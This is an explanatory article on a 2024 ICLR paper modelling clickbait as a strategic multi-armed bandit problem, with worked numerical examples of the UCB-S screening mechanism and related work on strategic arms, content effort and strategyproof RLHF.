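# The Strategic Click-Bandit: Kleine Buening and Co-authors on Deterring Clickbait in Recommendation

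## Clickbait as a learning problem with strategic providers

Clickbait is a headline, thumbnail or description that promises more than the item behind it delivers. It is most familiar from online news, but it occurs wherever sellers write their own listings. For example, an Airbnb host might photograph a cramped flat through a wide-angle lens and call it a spacious loft. More visitors open the page than if the photograph were honest, and some of them book, so the host gains from every extra visit. Airbnb may well lose, because visitors waste time on a flat they do not want, guests who book it complain, and the flat takes a place in the results that a better one could have had. None of this harms the host when they choose the photograph.

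In *Bandits Meet Mechanism Design to Combat Clickbait in Online Recommendation*, Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues (2024) treat clickbait as a problem of incentives. Airbnb, YouTube, Amazon, Yelp and Expedia all rely on providers (the people or firms that supply the items) for pictures, titles and descriptions. The paper proves that a platform that learns from clicks but ignores providers' incentives will generally keep losing value. It also presents an algorithm, UCB-S, under which providers who oversell risk removal.

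The four authors are Thomas Kleine Buening of the Alan Turing Institute in London, Aadirupa Saha of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, Christos Dimitrakakis of the University of Neuchâtel and Haifeng Xu of the University of Chicago. Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues (2023) presented a first version under the same title at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Honolulu. That version had the model and the main theorems but no simulations. A longer preprint followed in November 2023, and the final paper appeared at the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in Vienna as a spotlight presentation (5%, according to Kleine Buening's list of *Publications and Preprints*). Later that year, the same four again combined online learning with incentive design in *Strategic Linear Contextual Bandits* (2024).

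### Bandits, mechanisms and equilibria

The platform's side of the problem is a multi-armed bandit, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", that look alike but pay out at different rates. In each round the gambler pulls one arm and sees only what that arm pays. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, gives the example of a news site that shows each visitor one headline and earns 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 otherwise. The site has to divide its rounds between headlines that have done well so far and headlines it has hardly tried.

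Regret is the usual measure of a bandit algorithm's performance. It is the expected reward from playing the best arm in every round minus the expected reward of the arms the algorithm played. Some regret is unavoidable because the algorithm needs rounds to learn which arm is best, so the main concern is how fast regret grows with T, the number of rounds. If regret grows in proportion to T, the average loss per round stays constant, but if it grows only like √T, the average loss shrinks towards zero.

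One well-known way to achieve the slower growth is to be optimistic about uncertain arms. The algorithm computes an upper confidence bound for each arm, which is the highest value the arm could plausibly have given the data so far, and plays the arm with the highest bound. In the version Slivkins presents, the bound is the arm's average reward plus √(2 log T / n), where n is the number of times the algorithm has played the arm. Suppose T is 10,000. Headline A has averaged 0.30 over 2,500 showings, so its bound is about 0.39. Headline B has averaged only 0.10, but over just 100 showings, so its bound is about 0.53 and the algorithm shows B. If B's average stays at 0.10, its bound drops below A's after about 230 showings in all, and the algorithm goes back to A. The algorithm therefore plays an arm either because the arm looks good or because little is known about it. With K arms, the regret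 of this rule is at most on the order of √(KT log T).

All of this assumes that an arm's payout is a fixed property of the arm. In the news example, each headline has a constant click probability, and nobody rewrites headlines in response to the algorithm. On a real platform, people do rewrite them, so the problem also involves mechanism design, the part of economics that starts from a desired outcome and looks for rules under which self-interested people will produce it. Auctions are the standard example, and they influence behavior mainly through payments.

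Payments are not always possible, for example in voting or in matching kidney donors to patients. Procaccia and Tennenholtz, in *Approximate Mechanism Design Without Money*, argued that a designer can sometimes get honest behaviour without payments by accepting an outcome that is only approximately optimal. The platform in Kleine Buening and colleagues' model also neither fines nor pays anyone, and it can vary only how often it shows each item.

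The Strategic Click-Bandit uses the Nash equilibrium to predict what providers will do under a given rule. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each provider, in which no provider can gain by changing only its own choice. Suppose, for example, that a platform shows two items in strict rotation, 500 times each. A provider with a click-rate of 0.6 expects 300 clicks, and one with a click-rate of 1 expects 500, whatever the other provider does. So the only equilibrium is for both to write the most enticing listing they can.

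### The model

Kleine Buening and co-authors call their version of the problem the strategic click-bandit. A platform recommends one of K items in each of T rounds, and each item has its own provider. Item i has a post-click value μᵢ and a click-rate sᵢ, both between 0 and 1. The post-click value is the average reward the platform gets once a user has clicked, and the provider cannot change it. The provider does freely choose the click-rate, which is the probability that a user who sees the listing clicks on it.

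Events run in a fixed order:

1. The platform commits to a selection algorithm and makes it known to all providers.
2. Each provider writes a listing and thereby sets a click-rate, once, for the whole run. The platform does not see this number.
3. In each round the algorithm picks an item on the basis of past data, and the user clicks with probability sᵢ.
4. After a click, the provider earns 1 and the platform observes a noisy reward whose average is μᵢ. Without a click, nobody earns anything and the platform learns nothing new about the item's value.

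In the first step, the platform announces its rule before anyone writes a listing, so the rule influences what providers write. For this reason the authors also call it a mechanism. Because of the last step, the platform learns an item's click-rate faster than it learns what the item is worth. Showing an item with a click-rate of 0.1 a thousand times gives a thousand observations of whether users click, but only about a hundred of the item's worth.

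Providers want as many clicks as possible over the T rounds. A provider's expected total is the expected number of times it is shown multiplied by its click-rate. The provider controls the click-rate directly, and the platform can respond only by changing how often it shows the provider. The analysis is the same if providers earn different amounts per click, since each still wants more clicks. The assumption that providers maximize clicks fits a video maker who earns from traffic better than it fits the Airbnb host, who earns from bookings and gains nothing from a visitor who clicks and leaves.

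Kleine Buening and co-authors also assume that providers reach a Nash equilibrium, which requires each provider to know something about the competition. In the workshop version, each provider knows the post-click value of its own item and the highest value among all items. The conference paper mentions knowledge of the gap between these two values as one sufficient condition. An equilibrium is not guaranteed to exist, because a tiny change in a click-rate can make a provider's expected clicks jump. The researchers therefore prove existence separately for each algorithm they analyse, allowing providers to randomize over click-rates.

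### Where the two sides disagree

The platform's gain from recommending an item is a function u(s, μ) of the item's click-rate s and post-click value μ. The simplest choice is u = sμ, the expected reward per showing. Under this function the platform benefits from more clicks, as the provider does, so their interests don't conflict and the platform has no reason to deter clickbait. For example, an item of value 0.3 that everybody clicks earns the platform 0.3 per showing, and the same item with an honest listing earns it less.

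Kleine Buening and colleagues believe that platforms such as YouTube and Airbnb usually also care whether the listing matches the item. Their running example adds a penalty for mismatch:

u(s, μ) = sμ − λ(s − μ)²

The weight λ > 0 sets how much the platform minds. To find the click-rate it would like best, hold μ fixed and differentiate with respect to s. The derivative is μ − 2λ(s − μ), which is zero at

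s*(μ) = (1 + 1/(2λ)) μ

The second derivative is −2λ, so this point is a maximum. If the formula gives a number above 1, the desired click-rate is 1. The factor 1 + 1/(2λ) is greater than 1 because extra clicks are worth something to the platform, so it wants listings slightly more enticing than the item deserves. As λ grows, the desired click-rate approaches μ.

With λ = 5, the paper's value, the desired click-rate is 1.1 times the post-click value. An item with μ = 0.8 therefore has a desired click-rate of 0.88, which gives the platform a utility of 0.88 × 0.8 − 5 × 0.08² = 0.704 − 0.032 = 0.672 per showing. If the provider raises the click-rate to 1, utility falls to 0.8 − 5 × 0.2² = 0.600. The table lists these utilities alongside the provider's clicks and adds a weaker item for comparison.

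| Post-click value μ | Click-rate s | Expected clicks per 1,000 showings | Platform utility per showing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 800 | 0.640 |
| 0.8 | 0.88 (desired) | 880 | 0.672 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 1,000 | 0.600 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 (desired) | 550 | 0.263 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1,000 | −0.750 |

The platform and the provider both benefit as the better item's click-rate rises to 0.88. Beyond that, only the provider does. Raising the click-rate from 0.88 to 1 brings the provider about 14% more clicks for the same number of showings and lowers the platform's utility by about 11%. If the weaker item has a click-rate of 1, the platform would do better to show nothing. These numbers depend on the penalty, which is a modelling choice and not a measurement of any company's losses. The utility of a platform that earned its money from page views alone might be closer to u = sμ, and the platform would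 then have no reason of its own to fight clickbait.

The theorems cover a wider class of utility functions that satisfy three regularity assumptions. First, a small change in click-rate or post-click value changes the platform's utility by at most a proportionate amount. Second, if every provider set the click-rate the platform desires, the platform would always prefer the item with the higher post-click value. Third, the desired click-rate changes smoothly with post-click value and stays above some fixed positive level.

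The running example meets the third assumption only if post-click values stay above some positive minimum, because its desired click-rate is a multiple of μ and goes to zero along with μ. If every item is worth at least 0.1, for instance, the desired click-rate at λ = 5 is never below 0.11. The assumption is there because a platform that asks for very low click-rates gets few clicks and so learns very slowly which items are good. The workshop version did not include this requirement and instead says that a reasonable utility function would keep the desired click-rate at 0.1 or more.

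### Strategic regret

Ordinary regret is the wrong measure for this game because it takes the click-rates as given. Suppose the platform immediately finds the item with μ = 0.8 and recommends it in all 50,000 rounds, while its provider keeps the click-rate at 1. If no other item offers the platform more than 0.600 per showing, ordinary regret is zero, since the platform always chose the best available option. Yet it earned 0.600 per round when 0.672 was possible.

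The Strategic Click-Bandit therefore compares the platform with a more demanding benchmark, the best item at its desired click-rate. Strategic regret is the expected sum, over all T rounds, of the benchmark's utility minus the utility of the item shown, when providers play an equilibrium of the game the algorithm creates. In the example it comes to 0.072 × 50,000 = 3,600. A platform can incur it by showing the wrong item, or by showing the right one with a listing that oversells it.

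An algorithm may allow several equilibria, some better for the platform than others. Strong strategic regret is the regret in the worst equilibrium, and weak strategic regret is the regret in the best. An upper bound on strong strategic regret therefore holds in every equilibrium, as does a lower bound on weak strategic regret.

### Earlier strategic bandits

Researchers had studied bandit problems with self-interested parties before. Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins (2008), in *Characterizing Truthful Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanisms*, studied pay-per-click advertising, where advertisers may misstate what a click is worth to them and the auctioneer uses payments to keep their bids honest. Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-armed Bandit Problems with Strategic Arms*, let each arm keep part of the reward it generates and pass on the rest. If two arms worth 1 and 0.8 per round compete,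 the better arm must pass on slightly more than 0.8 to be chosen, so it keeps about 0.2. If both pass on nothing, a standard algorithm plays them about equally often, and they keep about 0.5 and 0.4 per round on average. Algorithms with good guarantees in the classical problem can therefore end up with almost no reward.

Providers in the click-bandit manipulate their listings; they don't withhold rewards or submit bids. The platform has to infer this manipulation from clicks while also learning what the items are worth, and it can't use payments. Kleine Buening and colleagues believe they are the first to study this combination. Because the platform is still estimating both click-rates and item values, it can only bring providers close to the desired click-rate, whereas earlier mechanisms could usually induce exactly the intended behaviour.

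## Proofs that ignoring incentives rewards clickbait

Accurate measurement is generally not enough to protect a platform from clickbait if the platform ignores how providers will respond to its ranking rule. Kleine Buening and colleagues show this in Proposition 4.1, which covers two such platforms that start with information a real one would have to learn. One knows every item's post-click value. The other also knows every click-rate, so it can tell how far each listing oversells its item. In equilibrium, both generally lose a fixed amount of utility in every round, so their strategic regret grows in proportion to T.

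The size of the loss depends on two numbers. The first, β, is what the platform loses per showing when the best item has a click-rate of 1 instead of its desired click-rate. The second, η, is the difference in utility between the best item and the runner-up when both have their desired click-rates. The proof assumes that only one item has the highest post-click value.

### A platform that knows what items are worth

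The first platform shows the item with the highest post-click value in every round, regardless of its listing. That item's provider gets all T showings and, with a click-rate of s, expects T × s clicks, which is largest at s = 1. This is true whatever the other providers do, so the best item has a click-rate of 1 in every equilibrium. The other providers get no clicks, however they write their listings. The platform loses β per round, or βT in total.

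In the paper's example, λ is 5, the best item is worth 0.8 and no other item is worth more than 0.7. As in the earlier example, the best item's utility falls from 0.672 to 0.600 when its click-rate rises from 0.88 to 1. This makes β 0.072, so the platform loses 3,600 units of utility over 50,000 rounds.

The paper gives both β and η as at least 0.1 in this example. Its formulas do give η = 0.1575 for a runner-up worth 0.7, but they give only 0.072 for β. The conclusion survives, because it needs only a positive β. (With λ = 6, β would be about 0.107.)

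β can also be zero, and then the proposition predicts no loss. This happens under the simple utility u = sμ, and also when an item is so good that its desired click-rate is already 1, which at λ = 5 means a post-click value of about 0.91 or more.

### A platform that also knows the click-rates

The second platform calculates the utility of every item as listed and shows the item with the highest utility. A provider who oversells can now lose its place to a competitor, so this seems a much better rule, but the provider of the best item can still oversell until the runner-up is about to overtake it.

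To see how far that is, take the highest utility the runner-up could offer, which it reaches at its own desired click-rate. For an item worth 0.7, the desired click-rate is 0.77 and the utility is 0.77 × 0.7 − 5 × 0.07² = 0.5145. The proof then has three steps:

1. While the best item offers the platform at least 0.5145, the platform shows it in every round, whatever the other providers do. (If two items tie, this platform picks the one with the higher post-click value.)
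2. Within that range the provider gets T × s clicks, so it prefers the highest click-rate in the range to any lower one.
3. A click-rate above that range cannot be part of an equilibrium. The runner-up could respond with a listing that wins every round, and the best item's provider would get no clicks at all.

The best item's provider therefore sets the highest click-rate at which the runner-up cannot overtake it. If that click-rate is 1, the platform loses β per round. Otherwise the best item offers exactly as much as the runner-up could, and the platform loses η. The loss per round is the smaller of β and η.

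With a runner-up worth 0.7, the best item still offers 0.600 at a click-rate of 1, well above 0.5145. Its provider therefore sets the click-rate to 1, and the platform loses the same 3,600 as before, even though it knows every click-rate.

A closer competitor does help. An item worth 0.78 could offer a utility of 0.6388. The best item's utility at click-rate s is 0.672 − 5(s − 0.88)², which falls to 0.6388 at s ≈ 0.96. Its provider raises the click-rate no further, and the platform loses about 0.033 per round. The table gives the equilibrium for several runners-up, with the best item worth 0.8 throughout.

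| Runner-up's post-click value | Highest utility the runner-up could offer | Best item's click-rate | Platform's loss per round | Loss over 50,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.515 | 1.00 | 0.072 | 3,600 |
| 0.75 | 0.591 | 1.00 | 0.072 | 3,600 |
| 0.78 | 0.639 | 0.96 | 0.033 | 1,659 |
| 0.79 | 0.655 | 0.94 | 0.017 | 835 |

Competition has no effect in this example until the runner-up is worth about 0.756. Above that, it limits clickbait but doesn't eliminate it. With a runner-up worth 0.79, the best item's click-rate is still 0.94, above the desired 0.88.

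When the runner-up is worth 0.78, this restraint also depends on the runner-up's provider, which has nothing to lose because the platform never shows its item. The equilibrium requires that provider to keep its click-rate at the desired 0.858. If it oversold instead, the best item's provider could safely raise its own click-rate.

If the platform instead broke ties at random, the best item's provider would want the highest click-rate below the point of a tie, but no such rate exists. Kleine Buening and co-authors show that in most cases there is then no exact equilibrium. They still construct choices from which no provider could gain more than a tiny amount by deviating, and the platform's loss again grows in proportion to T.

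The proposition covers only these two rules, and both assume knowledge that no real platform has. The researchers infer, without proving it for every such algorithm, that learning algorithms which ignore incentives will generally fail as well. The inference is plausible because an algorithm that learned the true values and then followed either rule would give providers much the same reasons to oversell.

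### Goodhart's law

Providers in this model want clicks, and clicks are a poor proxy for what an item is worth. This resembles Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart wrote more narrowly in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone relies on it for control. The ICLR paper discusses aligning vendors' incentives with the platform's objective, but the link to Goodhart's law is an interpretation.

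Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as the collapse, under optimization, of the statistical relationship between a goal and the proxy used for it. They distinguish four variants, and a news site that ranks articles by clicks could suffer from all of them:

- **Regressional:** some articles at the top got there partly by luck, so they are worse than their clicks suggest.
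- **Extremal:** clicks track quality among ordinary articles, but the relationship breaks down among the most-clicked ones.
- **Causal:** the site rewrites its own headlines to raise clicks, which leaves the articles no better.
- **Adversarial:** writers with goals of their own learn that clicks bring prominence, and write headlines to get them.

Clickbait on such a site is adversarial, and more specifically resembles what Manheim and Garrabrant call a cobra effect. The name comes from a story about colonial India, where the British authorities supposedly offered a reward for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect it. Similarly, a site that rewards clicks encourages writers to get them in the easiest way, and a misleading headline is easier to produce than a better article.

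The second platform in Proposition 4.1 doesn't fit this account. Manheim and Garrabrant's regulator relies on a proxy because it doesn't know enough to act on its goal directly. The second platform knows everything relevant and maximizes its true utility in each round, so it has no faulty measure for providers to exploit.

Later formal work on Goodhart's law also starts from a faulty measure. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the damage depends on how the discrepancy between measure and goal is distributed. If very large discrepancies are common enough, raising the measure can harm the goal. The second platform's discrepancy is always zero, yet it still loses 0.072 per round in the paper's example.

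The platform's mistake is to treat the listings as given. It correctly calculates that the best item, as listed, offers 0.600 and that no other item offers more. But the provider made the listing that misleading only because it knew the platform would accept 0.600. If the platform had credibly refused to show the item at any click-rate above 0.88, the provider would have chosen 880 clicks per thousand showings over none, and the platform would have earned 0.672.

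Once the provider has written a misleading listing, refusing it in favor of the runner-up worth 0.7 gives the platform at most 0.5145 per round instead of 0.600. A platform that picks the best available item each time will therefore never make this switch, however good its data. The platform needs good measurement to tell which listings to refuse, but better measurement alone is not enough to deter clickbait.

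### Misreported features and collusion

*Strategic Linear Contextual Bandits*, by the same four researchers, proves a similar result for a platform that relies on sellers' descriptions of their products. The paper assumes that an item's expected reward is a weighted sum of its features, such as its relevance to the current user. Sellers report these features and may lie to get their items shown as often as possible. The platform shows the item that has the highest expected reward according to the reported features.

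Even if the platform knows the correct weights, every provider ends up reporting the same features, the ones that look best. With K providers, one that reports anything less attractive than its rivals is never shown, but could get at least 1/K of the showings by exaggerating as much as possible. If all of them tie below the maximum, any one can take every showing by exaggerating slightly more. Once all the reports are identical, the platform can only choose at random. With two items worth 0.9 and 0.5, it would earn 0.7 per round on average, 0.2 less than if it always showed the better one. The researchers show that two learning algorithms fail in the same way, including one designed to withstand corrupted features.

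Misreporting leaves the platform unable to tell good items from bad, whereas the platforms in Proposition 4.1 find the best item but are harmed by its misleading listing. Competition pushes every provider to misreport as much as possible, although a close rival restrains clickbait when the platform can observe the overselling. A misleading listing also directly lowers the platform's utility, while a false report doesn't change the reward from showing the item.

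Competition can also fail because providers cooperate. *Strategic Arms with Side Communication Prevail Over Low-Regret MAB Algorithms* (Ben Yahmed, Calauzènes and Perchet, 2024) extends the model of Braverman and colleagues, in which each arm keeps part of the reward it generates, by letting arms exchange information with their neighbours in a network. The arms use this information to estimate which arm the algorithm is likely to pick next, and each arm offers the player less when it is more likely to be picked. This evens out the picks, so every arm gets about an equal share while handing over very little. If an arm falls too far behind its share, it abandons the scheme and offers its full reward.

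That threat keeps the arms in the scheme. While the scheme lasts, the best arm, worth μ₁ per round, keeps about μ₁/K per round on average. If the scheme collapses, the best arm has to outbid the second-best and can keep at most μ₁ − μ₂. The proof therefore assumes that μ₁ − μ₂ is no greater than μ₁/K.

Ben Yahmed and co-authors simulated 500,000 rounds with ten arms, the best of which was worth 0.9 per round. The player collected about 105,000 in total, while the best arm alone would have generated 450,000. According to the theory, the player's average revenue per round shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows, but in this run it was still about 0.21.

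Providers in the click-bandit have no reward to hold back, so this scheme doesn't carry over directly, but they could collude in another way. If two items are worth 0.8 and 0.78, the provider of the second could agree to oversell it so badly that it posed no threat. The first provider could then raise its click-rate from 0.96 to 1. The second provider would want something in return, because it could take all the traffic by going back to an honest listing. The click-bandit's equilibrium only rules out gains by a single provider acting alone, so it doesn't rule out this deal.

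### When quality takes effort

In the click-bandit, an item's post-click value is fixed. *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems* (Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues, 2026) studies providers who make new content in every round and choose how much effort to put into it. Each recommendation adds 1 to a provider's payoff, and effort reduces it. Providers care less about future rounds than about the present one.

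The platform uses versions of Hedge or EXP3, two standard learning algorithms that recommend a provider more often if its past content did well. The learning rate determines how strongly past results affect the next recommendation. To keep regret low, these algorithms typically use a small learning rate, often one that falls like 1/√t, where t is the round number.

This gives providers little reason to make good content. A good video costs effort now and only slightly raises the chance of a recommendation later. For Hedge, Hu and colleagues prove that equilibrium effort in round t is at most about

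(learning rate × δ/(1 − δ))^(1/(c − 1))

Here δ is the weight a provider gives to the next round relative to the current one, and c describes how steeply costs rise with effort. With δ = 0.9, c = 2 and a learning rate of 1/√t, effort is at most about 0.09 in round 10,000 and 0.009 in round 1,000,000. A similar bound holds for EXP3, which observes only the content it recommends.

Hu and colleagues' first remedy is to stop recommending any provider whose effort falls below a threshold. The threshold has to be low enough that staying is worth the effort it requires, or providers will make poor content and accept removal. With ten providers and the same δ and c, the threshold can be just under 0.3, and effort then stays at that level in every round but the last. The proof assumes that the platform observes every provider's content, including content it didn't recommend.

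Hu and colleagues study underinvestment, where the platform wants providers to put in more effort. A platform fighting clickbait instead wants them to refrain from something that takes no effort, so the remedies can differ. Earlier research discouraged gaming by delaying the platform's use of feedback, but a delay fails to encourage effort in Hu and colleagues' setting, because slow rewards are what cause the underinvestment.

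### Strategic feedback in AI training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train AI systems such as chatbots. People called labelers compare pairs of responses, and developers train the system to produce the kind that labelers prefer. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues ask what happens when labelers misstate their preferences to steer the result.

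In their model, each of k labelers values a system's behavior by a weighted sum of its features, and the aim is to maximize the labelers' average satisfaction. They prove that two existing methods give labelers a reason to lie. Under one of them, a single dishonest labeler can make the outcome almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. In their example, one labeler disagrees strongly with all the others and gains influence by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody actually cares about.

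A method is strategyproof if honesty is every labeler's best choice whatever the others do. A strategyproof voting rule must either always follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options, according to a classic theorem. The paper extends this to RLHF and shows that, with k labelers, any strategyproof method achieves in the worst case at most 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction.

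The proposed remedy provides only approximate honesty and uses medians, without payments. If three people report 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the median is 0.5. The third person can raise the average from 0.53 to 1.9 by reporting 5 instead of 0.9, but the median stays at 0.5. The algorithm, called Pessimistic Median of MLEs, uses each labeler's comparisons to estimate their weights and a range of plausible values. It takes the median for each feature and picks the behavior with the best worst-case result across the plausible medians.

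A labeler's possible gain from lying then shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons each labeler makes. This holds only if the system can vary its features independently and each labeler's comparisons cover the whole range of possible behavior. Even when every labeler is honest, the method loses some satisfaction. One part of the guaranteed limit on this loss comes from using a median instead of an average, and it shrinks only like 1/√k, where k is the number of labelers. Another part grows like k/√n, so keeping it constant while doubling the number of labelers takes four times as many comparisons from each.

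A clickbait provider changes the options a platform can choose from but doesn't change the platform's utility function. In RLHF, the goal is to satisfy the labelers, and the developer learns what would satisfy them only from their reports, so a dishonest labeler distorts the developer's estimate of the goal. The labelers in this model also give all their feedback before training, so the developer has no later rounds in which to exclude someone who lied.

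## Proofs that the threat of removal restrains clickbait

The platforms in Proposition 4.1 accept a misleading listing whenever it is still the best one on offer. UCB-S ("upper confidence bound with screening") instead permanently removes any provider whose click-rate is demonstrably different from the desired one, while searching for the item with the highest post-click value. Providers know this before they write their listings. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium under UCB-S, the platform's average loss per round shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer.

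### How UCB-S works

UCB-S starts with all K providers active and keeps two averages for each: the share of showings that led to a click, and the average reward after a click. It puts a confidence interval around each average. After n showings, the click-rate interval extends √(2 log T / n) to either side, and after m clicks, the value interval extends √(2 log T / m) to either side. Each round then has four steps:

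1. UCB-S shows the active provider whose value interval reaches highest. Click-rates play no part in this choice.
2. The user clicks or doesn't, and UCB-S updates the intervals.
3. UCB-S works out the desired click-rate for every post-click value in the item's value interval. This gives a range of click-rates that could be the desired one.
4. If the click-rate interval lies wholly above or wholly below that range, UCB-S removes the provider for good.

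If no active provider is left, UCB-S picks at random among all K for the remaining rounds.

The intervals protect honest providers from being removed because of bad luck. A provider at exactly the desired click-rate survives the whole run with probability at least 1 − 1/T², so over 50,000 rounds the chance of a wrongful removal is below one in two billion. The same margin also lets a provider who oversells slightly survive.

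### A worked example

The following numbers are calculated from the paper's formulas and are not reported in the paper. As before, the item is worth 0.8, λ is 5 and T is 50,000, so the desired click-rate is 0.88. The calculation assumes that the observed averages are exact and that UCB-S shows this provider in every round until removing it.

If the provider sets its click-rate to 1, every showing brings a click and n equals m. UCB-S removes the provider once

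1 − √(2 log T / n) > 1.1 × (0.8 + √(2 log T / n))

The left side is the lowest plausible click-rate, and the right side is the highest plausible desired click-rate. With T = 50,000, √(2 log T) is about 4.65, and the inequality holds once n passes about 6,600. The table gives the result for other click-rates.

| Click-rate | Removal | Provider's total clicks | Platform's loss per showing |
|---|---|---|---|
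| 0.88 (desired) | never | 44,000 | 0 |
| 0.92 | never | 46,000 | 0.008 |
| 0.95 | after about 20,000 showings | about 19,000 | 0.025 |
| 1.00 | after about 6,600 showings | about 6,600 | 0.072 |

The provider can raise its click-rate to just under 0.925 without ever being removed. It gains 2,000 clicks by going from 0.88 to 0.92, but loses more than 37,000 by going to 1. At 0.92, the platform loses 400 units of utility over the run. The platforms in Proposition 4.1 lose 3,600 to the same item when its closest rival is worth 0.7.

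Once UCB-S has removed every provider, it chooses among them at random, so providers who all oversell eventually get traffic back. A provider can still do better by overselling less. Suppose two items are both worth 0.8 and both providers set a click-rate of 1. UCB-S removes both within about 13,300 rounds and then chooses between them at random, so each ends up with about 25,000 clicks. But if one provider lowers its click-rate to 0.92, UCB-S removes the other after 6,600 showings, and the remaining provider collects about 39,900 clicks from the other rounds. Both providers setting a click-rate of 1 is therefore not an equilibrium in this example. Kleine Buening and co-authors prove more generally that, in equilibrium, the expected number of rounds with no active provider stays below a constant, however long the run.

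### What providers do in equilibrium

Lemma 5.1 shows that UCB-S always has at least one equilibrium, though providers may choose their click-rates at random in it. Chance decides each click, so a slightly higher click-rate makes removal only slightly more likely. A provider's expected clicks therefore vary continuously with everyone's click-rates, and a theorem by Irving Glicksberg guarantees an equilibrium in games with this property.

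Theorem 5.2 then limits how far click-rates can stray. In every equilibrium, provider i exceeds its desired click-rate by at most the order of

H × max(Δᵢ, √(K log T / T))

Here Δᵢ is the item's value gap, and H measures how quickly the desired click-rate changes with post-click value (1.1 in the example).

For the provider of the best item, the gap is zero and only the second term matters. UCB-S needs on the order of log T / ε² showings to detect an excess of ε. A top provider that avoids removal gets at least on the order of T/K showings, even if all K items are equally good. To avoid removal, it must keep ε too small to detect in that many showings, which means at most on the order of √(K log T / T). This limit shrinks as the run gets longer, because the platform collects more data. In the example, making the run 100 times as long would lower the highest safe click-rate from just under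 0.925 to about 0.885.

Weaker providers can exaggerate more because the platform collects less data on them. UCB-S shows an item with gap Δ only about log T / Δ² times before concentrating on something better, which is too few to detect an excess much smaller than Δ. Suppose the example includes a second item worth 0.7, whose desired click-rate is 0.77. UCB-S mostly stops showing it after about 1,450 clicks. Even if its click-rate is 1, the click-rate interval at that point still reaches down to 0.88, while the range of possible desired click-rates reaches up to 0.90. Because the two overlap, this provider can write the most enticing listing possible and never face removal.

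The weaker item would gain little by overselling, however. UCB-S chooses items by estimated value, and it keeps showing the same item until somebody clicks because its estimates don't change before then. The weaker item gets roughly 1,450 clicks with either listing, and overselling only reduces the number of showings it needs to get them. Theorem 5.2 sets a limit for such providers but doesn't show that they reach it.

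Kleine Buening and co-authors prove that every provider's equilibrium click-rate is at least the desired one, and the same feature explains why. The platform learns an item's value only from clicks, so a dull listing can delay the discovery that an item is poor. But the click-rate interval keeps narrowing in the meantime, which brings removal closer.

### How much the platform still loses

Theorem 5.3 turns these limits on click-rates into a limit on strategic regret, the platform's loss against always showing the best item at its desired click-rate. In every equilibrium, the regret is at most of the order

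LH × (√(KT log T) + Σ log T / Δᵢ)

where L measures how quickly the platform's utility changes with click-rate and value, and the sum covers all items with a positive gap.

The first term comes from overselling by the best providers. Their click-rates are too high by at most order √(K log T / T), which adds up to √(KT log T) over T rounds. The second term comes from showing weaker items. Each showing adds a loss of order Δ, because the item's value, its desired click-rate and its provider's excess all differ from the ideal by an amount proportional to Δ. About log T / Δ² showings therefore add up to a loss of log T / Δ. UCB-S might also remove the best provider before the end, but the proof shows that in equilibrium this loses, on average, no more than the last √(KT) rounds.

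The second term becomes very large when gaps are tiny. But showing an item with a tiny gap Δ loses little each round, so the total loss from it over T rounds is at most of order ΔT. Applying this limit to items with gaps below about √(K log T / T) gives an overall bound of order √(KT log T), whatever the gaps. The ordinary upper-confidence-bound algorithm achieves the same rate when nobody is strategic.

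In the detailed proofs, parts of the bound are also divided by the desired click-rate, a factor that the main theorem statements include in a constant. If the platform wants a click-rate of only 0.1, those parts become at least ten times larger.

These guarantees describe how the loss grows with the number of rounds, and they are little help in estimating the loss over 50,000 rounds. In the running example L is 11 and H is 1.1, so with four providers LH√(KT log T) is already about 17,800, roughly five times the 3,600 that the incentive-unaware platforms lose. The true loss is probably far smaller. The proof assumes that the platform's loss is proportional to a provider's excess click-rate, but in the running example it is λ times the square of the excess. With a single provider at the highest safe click-rate, the platform would lose about 500 over 50,000 rounds and only about 730 over 5 million.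 By this calculation, the part of the loss due to clickbait by the best provider grows like log T instead of √T.

Theorem 5.5 gives a lower bound on regret. For any mechanism that has an equilibrium, there are a utility function and a set of item values for which the regret is at least of order √(KT) in every equilibrium. The regret of UCB-S is within a factor of about √(log T) of this bound.

The proof uses the utility u = sμ, under which the platform and the providers both want more clicks. All items are worth 0.5 except one, which is better by a small multiple of √(K/T), so little that T rounds are barely enough to find it. The proof shows that a mechanism can't make the search easier by inducing the weaker providers to set a click-rate of zero, which would make the best item stand out. If a weak provider received very few showings, it could copy the click-rate of the provider with the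 most showings. The platform couldn't reliably tell the two apart and would have to give the imitator at least about T/(2K) showings, so the original choices were not an equilibrium.

Since there is no clickbait to deter under u = sμ, the lower bound measures the loss from having to learn which item is best. It doesn't establish a minimum loss from deterring clickbait, and the logarithmic loss in the running example suggests that this loss can be much smaller.

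### What the guarantees assume

A provider in the model keeps the same listing for the whole run, but people on YouTube or Airbnb can change a title or photograph at any time. UCB-S screens the average click-rate, so a provider could stay at 0.88 for two thirds of the run and then switch to 1. The average would be 0.92, and the provider would get the same 46,000 clicks as before without facing removal. The platform would lose about 1,200 instead of 400, because its loss rises with the square of the excess. Kleine Buening and co-authors leave open whether their design still works when providers adapt during the run.

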